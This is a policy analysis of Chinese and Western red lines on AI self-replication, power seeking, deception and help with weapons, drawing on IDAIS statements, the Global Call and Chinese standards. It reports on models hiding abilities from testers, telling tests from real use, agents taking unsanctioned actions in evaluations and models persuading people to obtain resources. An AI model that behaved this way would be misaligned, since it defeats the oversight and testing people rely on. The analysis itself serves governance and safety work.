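# Chinese and Western red lines on AI self-replication and help with weapons

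## What is a red line for AI, and who has drawn one?

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit that an AI system, its developer or its user must never cross, whatever the benefit. Scientists, campaigners, companies and governments in China and the West have proposed many such limits since 2023. Two recurring ones are that AI systems must not copy or improve themselves without human approval, and must not help people build weapons of mass destruction. Leading scientists from both sides have signed the same prohibitions on these behaviours, but their governments have mostly named the same dangers without prohibiting the behaviours.

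The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) reserves the term "red line" for uses and behaviours of AI "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign, which began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Many texts described as red lines set a weaker limit. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, for instance, leading developers promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A developer with good enough safeguards could therefore keep its promise while building what the scientists wanted nobody to build. Some proposals also put a yellow line below the red one, an early-warning level at which stronger precautions begin.

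### Limits on use and limits on behaviour

Some red lines limit how people may use AI. In 2024, for example, the Chinese and American heads of state both accepted the principle that nobody may hand the decision to launch nuclear weapons to an AI system.

Other red lines limit what an AI system itself may do, even at a user's request. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a group that included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said, for example, that an AI agent must not spy on people through webcams, even where spying would help it with a legitimate task. The group also expected enforcement to differ, because authorities usually punish misuse after it happens, as they do with other human conduct, but can impose design requirements on a system before its release. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, working in Beijing, have argued for red lines that constrain both advanced AI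 and the people behind it.

Autonomous replication (Chinese texts usually say "self-replication") is when an AI system makes a working copy of itself without human approval, so a red line against it is a limit on AI behaviour. Weapons help is harder to classify because it can involve both misuse by a person who asks how to make a nerve agent and misbehaviour by the chatbot that answers. The *Global Call* treats it as a matter of AI behaviour, as does Russell's group. This puts the burden on developers to build systems that refuse, whereas a limit on use would leave more of that burden to the police.

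### Capabilities, actions and outcomes

Chinese and Western scientists signed the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in Beijing, at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Its wording bans three different kinds of thing: a capability, an action and an outcome. Unless people explicitly approve and help, no AI system "should be able to" copy or improve itself, so a system that could copy itself unaided would break this rule even if it never did so. No system should "take actions" to unduly increase its power, a rule that a system breaks only by acting. No system should "substantially increase the ability" of anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, and checking whether this has happened requires looking at what people manage to do with the system's help.

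Russell signed the Beijing statement and also contributed to the World Economic Forum list, where the corresponding line is that AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves. Suppose a model shows its testers, at their request and in a sealed laboratory, that it could copy itself without help, and never tries it anywhere else. It would cross the Beijing line by having that ability but, on a natural reading, would not cross the World Economic Forum's, which bans the action.

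All three wordings came up again in London in December 2025, when 76 experts from 16 countries met privately. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), participants discussed bans on systems that update their own parameters in real time, on deploying any model capable of hidden communication with other AI systems, and on answers that help malicious people develop weapons. These ideas had notable support but no full consensus. The broadest proposed capability ban covers superintelligence, AI that outthinks people at nearly everything. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that more than 1,000 experts and public figures want nobody to develop it until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support. This is strictly speaking a moratorium, since the ban could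 be lifted if those conditions were met.

Russell's group also said that for a red line to be workable, the prohibited behaviour should be clear enough to measure, obviously unacceptable, and the same everywhere. The group acknowledged that advice on weapons is hard to define clearly, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intentions and existing knowledge. By contrast, self-replication may allow a clear technical definition because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. For vaguer cases, the post suggests marking what is definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable, then working through examples until little remains in between.

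### The basic terms

Capability is what a system can do when someone asks or pushes it to. Testers measure it by trying hard to draw out the behaviour. If the behaviour does not appear, they may not have tried hard enough.

Propensity is what a system tends to do without being told to. Testers measure it by giving the system some freedom and watching what it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, warned that both measurements have become less reliable because models now more often distinguish tests from real use (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

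A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A July 2023 white paper introduced the term. Some of the researchers behind it explained in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, that they meant models that could severely threaten public safety. Their examples of dangerous capabilities included helping people acquire weapons of mass destruction and evading human control, so the term covered both subjects of the red-line debate from the start. People have since used it more loosely, often to mean little more than "very capable".

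An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot recall copies or stop users from training them to no longer refuse requests. This matters especially for China because many of its best-known models are open-weight. In its report on the international survey, China Daily named DeepSeek's R1 and the Qwen, Hunyuan and Kimi series among those that had narrowed the gap to the leading closed models, in some cases to less than a year.

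Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Replication can contribute directly to this, since a copy on someone else's computers keeps running when the developer shuts down the original. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next one easier, can also contribute because the system may change faster than anyone can check it. Bengio and colleagues also describe a passive version, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they gradually lose control without any system resisting them.

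Weapons uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to make a weapon. An uplift study measures it by comparing a group given the AI system with a group that has, for example, only the internet. The weapons are usually chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN). In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

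### Who writes red lines, and with what force

Joint statements by scientists have no legal force, but they may still have some influence. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), credits such meetings with informing later official negotiations. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists took their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account in IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything, and the organisers had good reason to report it.

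Campaigns are no more binding. The *Global Call* has more than 300 prominent signatories and asks governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, but it endorses no particular red line and leaves the exact wording to scientists and diplomats.

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes for itself, naming dangerous capabilities and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, and add that most such efforts remain voluntary. In China, 17 companies have made voluntary commitments through an industry alliance. As AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from a coalition of civil society groups, points out, the weakness is that the companies set, measure and judge their own limits. Employees sometimes want more than their employers have promised. In *Pacing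 the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 staff of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but they did not say where it should stop.

Government instruments vary in how binding they are. Technical guidance, such as China's AI Safety Governance Framework, tells developers what to avoid or control but doesn't compel them. Political declarations publicly commit governments to a position but carry no penalty for ignoring it. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that 89 countries and the EU endorsed one such declaration, the New Delhi Declaration, whose seven themes include skills, wider access and trustworthy AI.

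The plainest prohibitions on AI self-replication and help with weapons are in texts without legal force, so no regulator or court can punish anyone under them. The OECD-hosted post *AI governance through global red lines* lists the outright bans in the EU's AI Act, which cover such things as subliminal manipulation, social scoring and certain kinds of biometric identification, but not self-replication or help with weapons. China's binding rules for generative AI have a different focus, requiring providers to show that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. Weapons are partly an exception, because the treaties on biological and chemical weapons already bind the states that joined them, although they were not written with chatbots in mind. No comparable treaty covers AI self-replication.

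### Neither side is one actor

The terms "China" and "the West" are convenient but a little misleading, because neither is a single actor. On the Chinese side, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main internet and AI regulator, while the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that other governments have set up. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, traces CnAISDA to years of manoeuvring by influential figures, beginning with a small group of worried scientists in the late 2010s. Its leaders include Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a paper from MIRI, an American research institute. All three signed the Beijing red lines, but their signatures don't commit the CAC or the companies that build the models, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba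 and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Of these three, only Z.ai signed the Global Call as a company.

The Western side is at least as divided. It includes the US federal government, American states with their own AI laws, the EU, Britain with its AI Security Institute, and the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The United States took part only at working level in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* recounts that a White House adviser spoke there about adoption and economic growth, while the European Commission delivered a separate statement for the EU. In September, Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) also reported the American president at odds with other leaders. The split shows even in the international survey of the evidence,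 because China's government was among those that nominated its advisers and the American government was not. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain could use its G20 presidency to seek guardrails against loss of control, but would need the support of both the US and China.

Before the Geneva meeting, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions on priorities, according to the Brookings account. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. This fits the gap between scientists and governments.

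### The main texts and meetings, 2023 to 2026

- October 2023: Chinese and Western scientists issued the first IDAIS statement, near Oxford.
- November 2023: Governments at Bletchley Park named misuse and problems of control among the risks of frontier AI.
- March 2024: The second IDAIS meeting, in Beijing, produced five red lines, including those on replication and weapons.
- May 2024: Companies and governments in Seoul promised to set thresholds for severe risks.
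- August 2024: The EU's AI Act entered into force.
- September 2024: IDAIS scientists in Venice called AI safety a "global public good".
- July 2025: IDAIS scientists in Shanghai called for red lines that outsiders can verify.
- September 2025: China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 appeared, and the Global Call began in New York.
- February 2026: Governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.
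- May 2026: The US and China agreed at a Beijing summit to start new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported.
- July 2026: Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN dialogue in Geneva, by the count in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.
- July 2026: *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) set out a research agenda that includes assessing the risk of loss of control.
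- September 2026: Leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).
- September 2026: A proposal for a US-Chinese system of alerts about dangerous AI incidents emerged from talks between the two countries, which Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, described.
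- October 2026: Researchers asked for an international body with the power to enforce safety standards, in an appeal that Reuters covered in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

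## What did Chinese and Western scientists agree to prohibit?

The most specific prohibitions that scientists from both sides have signed are the five red lines that IDAIS issued in Beijing in March 2024. In slightly shortened form, they are:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist.
- Power seeking: no AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
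- Assisting weapon development: no AI system should make anyone substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

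The signatories called the list "non-exhaustive" and promised to build on it at later meetings. Today in the Markets reported that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, said at the time that governments around the world should impose the red lines.

### What the wording bans

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception all ban a capability. The replication line is especially broad. It covers both exact copies and the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so an AI agent that trained its own successor unaided would break it without copying anything. The signatories asked for human approval "and assistance", so on a literal reading a system that did all the work of copying itself would still break the line even if an engineer had approved it.

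The cyberattack red line is narrower because it covers only attacks that a system executes by itself. A model that writes malicious code for a criminal to run does not cross it. The line also depends on how much damage an attack does, so testers would have to estimate the real-world damage without launching the attack.

The red line on power seeking is the only one that prohibits actions rather than an ability. A ban on the ability to gain power would have been hard to write, since almost any capable system could gain influence somewhere. Even the ban on actions depends on what counts as "unduly" increasing a system's power. An agent that rents extra computing time to finish a job has gained a little power, for example, but most people would not mind.

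The weapons line concerns a model's effect on people, so whether a model crosses it depends partly on who is using it. The line mentions only the design of weapons, which on its own would leave out help with growing a pathogen or buying equipment. The reference to the two conventions may cover such help, because those treaties also forbid producing and acquiring the weapons. But only states can join the treaties, and the signatories did not explain what it would mean for software to violate one.

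The red line on deception protects the other four. The signatories wanted developers to demonstrate convincingly, for instance through rigorous experiments, that their systems would not cross the lines. But if a model detects that it is being tested and hides its ability to copy itself, the developer and a regulator relying on the results could both wrongly conclude that it is safe. A model could hide weapons knowledge or hacking ability in the same way. This is presumably why the line covers only deception about the other four. A model that deceived testers skilfully would also hide the deception, so testers need evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as readings of its internal activity.

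*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. It found that their prohibitions address what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm. Banning a capability would let regulators step in earlier, but they would then have to stop products that had not yet hurt anyone.

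### Oxford, Venice and Shanghai

The group first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces the statement from that meeting. Its signatories recommended defining clear red lines and immediately shutting down any system that crossed one, "including all copies", but they didn't specify any red lines. They did warn that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control. They worried that copies would make a system harder to switch off, but didn't propose banning the copying itself until they met in Beijing five months later.

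The Venice meeting of September 2024 added no new red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says developers should show the authorities that their systems would not cross red lines "such as those defined" in Beijing. It also proposes early-warning thresholds below the red lines, which are in effect yellow lines. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, while one above it would need much stronger evidence of safety. Futurism complained that the statement emphasized remedies but was relatively vague about the risks. That criticism is fair if one reads the statement alone, but the statement relies on the Beijing list for its red lines. The signatories conceded that they needed more scientific consensus on risks and red lines.

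In Shanghai, in July 2025, the group again addressed deception by AI systems. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a safety organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, noted that earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future. This time the signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at control. They asked for global, verifiable red lines on behaviour, which IDAIS described as actions that AI must never take. Most of the Beijing list consisted of a different kind of rule. A ban on behaviour is easier to adopt once systems already have the ability, but violations can be detected only when a system acts.

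### Did the London meeting drop replication?

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Its statement, which appears in both languages in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), concerns cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors, from terrorist groups to lone individuals. The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level hacking capabilities within a year. They also wrote that in two years frontier systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts in biology to outperforming them on open-ended questions, laboratory troubleshooting and protocol writing.

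The statement sets no red line on replication and never uses the term. It mentions loss of control once, near the end, as one of the "risks ahead" for which the troubles in cybersecurity should serve as a warning.

The evidence nevertheless suggests that the signatories postponed the issue of replication. It does not fit naturally in a statement about misuse by people, just as biology had little place in a meeting about deception. The signatories included Bengio and others who had signed the Beijing red lines, and they withdrew none of those lines. They also seem to have ordered the dangers by when they expected them, with cyberattacks first, biology "not far behind" and loss of control later. They added that preparing before capabilities emerge must become the default.

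That order already looks less certain. In July 2026, as Schwab and colleagues recount, the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers disclosed that AI agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. The events were failures of control, though not cases of replication, and they were disclosed three months after scientists had put that risk last. Postponing a ban on an ability also makes it less useful, because such a ban is most useful before anyone has built a system with that ability.

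The London statement departs further from the Beijing list on weapons and hacking. Its signatories recommended restricting high-consequence biological capabilities to validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, until broader defences mature. They also wanted identity checks for the most capable hacking models, with early access for trusted defenders. A system that the Beijing list rules out may therefore exist under the London recommendations if its developer controls who can use it. The scientists appear to have accepted that some of the capabilities they had hoped to prohibit were being developed anyway.

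### Who signed, and for whom

Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell signed all five statements, according to IDAIS's lists of signatories for the first four and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) for the fifth. Ya-Qin Zhang, the fourth founder of the series, is a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. He took part in Venice but is not listed as a signatory of the Venice statement.

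About two dozen people signed in Beijing. The Chinese signatories included Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; and the leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the research institute that co-hosted the meeting. Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner from Toronto, was among the Western signatories. The AI developers represented were Chinese. Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research signed, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind did. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed later, in Venice and Shanghai.

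They all signed as individuals. The lists give their posts, but the statements don't commit any university, company or ministry to anything. The original list from the Oxford meeting gives a post for everyone except Karine Perset, who works for the OECD. Her post may have been left out because an international official has more reason than a professor to avoid seeming to sign for an employer.

The signatories closest to the Chinese state were probably Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai. Both work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank that advises on policy and helps set standards. Several other signatories lead CnAISDA. According to Concordia AI, an official of China's main economic planning agency publicly confirmed for the first time in July 2025 that institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government".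 *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) still describes "substantial domestic challenges" ahead of CnAISDA. Its leaders can get a hearing from the state but cannot bind it.

### What signatories of the Global Call endorsed

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has many more supporters but is much less specific. It warns of engineered pandemics, manipulation, mass unemployment and the weakening of human control, among other things. Its only demand is an international agreement by the end of 2026. It does not mention replication, and its closest reference to weapons is the warning about engineered pandemics.

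Both subjects appear on the campaign's website (titled *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* in French), among ten example red lines that the organisers say they do not specifically endorse. Six concern uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The other four concern cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that people cannot immediately switch off if they lose control of them.

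The organisers credit the self-replication example to Chinese and American scientists, but changed the wording to prohibit systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without human authorisation. The new wording drops the requirement for human assistance, so a system that does all the copying itself might be acceptable if it cannot start without permission. The organisers would ban both the development and the deployment of self-replicating systems, but only the deployment of systems that facilitate weapons of mass destruction. Under that wording, a company could build a system that facilitates such weapons and keep it in the laboratory.

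Signing the Call therefore meant endorsing the idea of red lines, but not necessarily these particular ones. That may help explain why such a wide range of people signed. Chinese signatories included Yao, Zhang, Xue and Yi Zeng. Western signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, along with former presidents, Nobel laureates and sitting legislators. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, also signed.

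Unlike the IDAIS statements, the Call lists organisations separately, which makes it clearer which employers have committed themselves. Z.ai, BAAI and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance are on the list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not, although some of their senior staff signed personally. An organisation's signature is a stronger commitment than an employee's, but here it still supports only the general demand.

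### The workshops and the Athens Roundtable

After the launch, the campaign held six workshops in New York, London, Singapore, Delhi and France. According to *Appel mondial*, the same six domains came up independently in every workshop: help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, autonomous weapons, the safety of children and large-scale manipulation. "Independently" overstates the case, because the same campaign convened all six workshops. A bigger problem for comparing China and the West is that none of the workshops took place in China. The organisers' list of represented governments includes the EU, Britain, Brazil, India and Japan but neither China nor the United States, though they mention researchers from frontier companies in the US and "the East".

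One of the six was the Athens Roundtable, the private meeting of experts in London in December 2025. According to The Future Society, its participants arrived at seven domains. They treated manipulation and children's safety as one domain, and added autonomous control of critical infrastructure, as well as human rights and justice.

| Subject | Beijing red lines, 2024 | Domains common to the workshops | Athens Roundtable domains |
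|---|---|---|---|
| Replication and self-improvement | Own line | Under loss of control | Under loss of control |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Own line | Own domain | Own domain |
| Cyberattacks | Own line | Own domain | Own domain |
| Deception | Own line | Not listed separately | Under loss of control |
| Power seeking | Own line | Not listed separately | Partly, through limits on access to money and computing |
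| Autonomous weapons | No | Own domain | Own domain |
| Manipulation | No | Own domain | Joint domain with children's safety |
| Children's safety | No | Own domain | Joint domain with manipulation |
| Critical infrastructure | No | No | Own domain |
| Human rights and justice | No | No | Own domain |

Weapons and cyberattacks remain separate items throughout, but replication becomes part of a broader topic. Participants at the Roundtable called attempts at self-replication an unacceptable risk but did not propose a red line against copying itself. They discussed preventing it by denying advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them and any access to large financial or cloud computing services. These limits may be easier to check than a ban on an ability, since an engineer can inspect a system's permissions. Participants doubted that the limits would be enough, because a capable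 model might find a back door or persuade a person to obtain the resources for it.

The Roundtable's wording on weapons is stricter than Beijing's. It would forbid AI systems to give any response containing information that can help malicious people develop CBRN weapons, and it omits Beijing's qualifier "substantially". Taken literally, that could cover a lot of ordinary chemistry. Several participants preferred to build on the existing weapons treaties, arguing that a new one might be weaker. They were more pessimistic about loss of control, where they thought any universal red line would first require the US and China to coordinate.

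### Did the organisers gather people who already agreed?

All of these texts are limited evidence of agreement between China and the West, because organisers choose whom to invite and guests who dislike the draft need not sign it. More than 20 experts attended the first dialogue, and only some signed, according to Tsinghua University. Researchers who think talk of AI catastrophe is overblown also have little reason to attend. Bengio, Yao and Russell signed all five IDAIS statements and the Global Call, so the six texts are far from independent evidence of agreement.

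The scientists also took their proposals to people outside the group. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) recounts that in Beijing they briefed officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, who is not among the Beijing signatories. They briefed officials and executives again in Shanghai. The briefings show that powerful people were willing to listen. Around the time of the Shanghai briefing, Hinton also met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, but Concordia AI points out that the official summaries of Hinton's meetings do not include which risks were discussed.

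Noema, the magazine of the institute that co-hosted the Venice dialogue, compares the series of dialogues to the Cold War conferences of scientists that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Those scientists were also self-selected and were still useful, but governments had to negotiate the treaties.

Better evidence against the objection comes from two people who are not on the Shanghai list of signatories. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Zheng Nanning warned that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control. He had briefed the Politburo on AI that April and had not previously spoken in public about the safety of frontier AI. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned at the same conference of AI misuse involving CBRN weapons. Two of Yu's colleagues had signed only days earlier. Concordia AI records that Zheng and Yu were concerned about the dangers, but not that they supported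 the scientists' prohibitions.

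## What do official Chinese texts rule out?

In their main texts on AI safety, Chinese officials have not forbidden AI systems to copy themselves. They come closest to forbidding help with weapons of mass destruction in guidance that developers may legally ignore. They name both dangers, and their language has become stronger since 2024. But the specific warnings come from technical committees, while the president and the regulators have mostly asked in general terms for AI to stay under human control.

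### The president and the Party

The text with the most political authority is Xi Jinping's speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He added that measures "to forestall loss of control" need to be constantly refined. He did not mention self-replication or weapons. The speech is not law, but other officials take their wording from it. The conference chair's statement repeats Xi's list of measures and his demand for human control almost word for word.

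How much Xi was ruling out depends on what "loss of control" (失控, shīkòng) means. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, notes that Chinese writers have no established definition of the term for AI. In general use it can mean that a machine no longer works as its rules or users require, or that people can no longer manage it. Official English texts use "loss of control" for a self-driving car that malfunctions, for the spread of knowledge about weapons, and for an AI that competes with humanity for power. MIRI presents Xi's words as a warning that AI could escape human control, which is a fair reading given what he said about human control in the same speech, but he did not describe what might escape or how.

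In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi (求是, "Seeking Truth"), published a more explicit warning. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* argued that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and raised the possibility that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself extremely fast, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

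Qiushi belongs to the Party's Central Committee, so its editors would be unlikely to print an argument that the leadership found unacceptable. Officials who share the worry can now cite the essay without much risk. But the essay doesn't oblige anyone to act, and printing an argument is a much smaller step than adopting it as policy. The essay also carries far less weight than a speech by Xi.

### Laws, rules and standards

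No binding Chinese law or mandatory standard appears to name AI self-replication or AI help with weapons. A broader AI law might do so, but it is still at an early stage. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into such legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In November the country's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Neither statement indicates what the law would prohibit.

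The most relevant regulatory text so far is a set of guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other authorities jointly issued in May 2026. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour by agents and to recover from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The regulators listed "operational loss of control" among the risks, alongside data poisoning, manipulation of algorithms and system vulnerabilities.

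An agent that copied itself to another server without permission would presumably count as behaving improperly, so a developer who followed the guidelines should be able to stop it. This requirement is probably the closest thing in Chinese regulation to a rule against unauthorised replication. It requires developers to catch the act but, unlike the Beijing red lines, does not stop them from building an agent capable of it. Guidelines also rank below laws and formal regulations in China.

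A more detailed text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), covers chatbots and other generative AI services. This national standard took effect in November 2025. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as recommended (推荐, tuījiàn), not mandatory. But it is meant to support the registration and testing of services that could influence public opinion, so a company that ignored it would be taking a risk. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it.

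The word for "safety" in the title, 安全 (ānquán), also means "security", and the drafters interpret it broadly. An appendix lists 31 risks, beginning with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. The list also includes discrimination, unfair competition and defamation, but not self-replication or CBRN weapons. The nearest entries are the promotion of terrorism and a catch-all for content that other laws prohibit. Providers must also make their models refuse "obviously extreme" questions, which might cover a request for a nerve agent recipe.

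At least 90% of the answers that testers sample from a model must be free of all 31 risks. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for biased or unpleasant remarks but would be disastrous for working weapons instructions, so the threshold suggests that the drafters were not thinking about weapons.

The omission is odd because the drafters worked from an earlier document that covered both subjects, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). In that document, TC260, a technical committee under the CAC that writes many of China's AI standards, told providers to "exercise caution" towards AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on misuse such as writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard has no such passage in its requirements or its list of risks.

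The drafters may have dropped the call for caution because a national standard needs requirements that someone can check, and an assessor cannot easily check whether a company has been cautious. That does not explain why they also dropped the mention of weapons. They asked providers to write at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of the political and discrimination risks, and they could have added 50 about pathogens.

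### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The clearest official descriptions of both dangers are in the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a catalogue of risks with suggested countermeasures that TC260 first published in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The last entry, under ethical risks, is loss of control. It describes a future in which AI acquires outside resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from humans.

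The catalogue ends with a table that matches risks to countermeasures. The only technical countermeasure it lists for AI that becomes uncontrollable is efficient emergency controls for systems in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. Such controls could help a power company shut down a faulty system, but they would do little about a model that copied itself out of a research laboratory. The governance measures are more general, such as registering systems above a certain level of computing capacity and training more specialists.

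TC260's framework covers weapons in more detail. It warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that "non-experts" need to design, synthesise, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This describes weapons uplift without using the term. It also covers more of the process than the scientists' red line from six months earlier, which named only design and otherwise relied on the biological and chemical weapons conventions. TC260 recommended that developers keep sensitive data about these weapons out of their training sets, remove features that people might abuse, and trace what their systems end up doing. The framework comes closest to a prohibition in its recommendation on training data, whereas the scientists wanted to limit what models produce.

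China's computer emergency response centre, which also works under the CAC, organised a second version with research institutes and companies. Its loss-of-control scenario, published in September 2025, begins with a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that the drafters think it "cannot be excluded". They also added a governance principle, 可信应用、防范失控, or "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

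This principle comes with engineering advice in a new appendix, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The appendix puts human control first and recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages. For "extreme situations", the drafters suggest circuit breakers and one-click controls. A developer can fairly easily build these into a service that runs on its own computers, but cannot use them on downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The drafters recognised that open models carry risks, including making it easier for criminals to train malicious versions. They proposed assessing more carefully how security flaws spread from one model to another, a response Sheehan and Singer call "unsatisfying".

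The second version also gives more detail on how a model gets information about weapons. Its training data may include the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and retrieval tools can fetch more while it is answering a question. Terrorists could use the combination to design, make and use such weapons. The drafters again recommended excluding sensitive data from training, but this solves only part of the problem they described, because a model with a search tool can look up what its developer removed.

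The CAC calls the second version of the framework a "technical document" in its announcement, which is translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. According to the newsletter, the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and instead keeps its influence by updating the framework annually.

Guidance can turn into firmer requirements in China fairly quickly, however. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025. Ten days after the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. The grades would depend on how intelligent a system is, what it is for and how widely people use it. Regulators could use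 such a scale to set a yellow or red line.

### Texts for foreign governments

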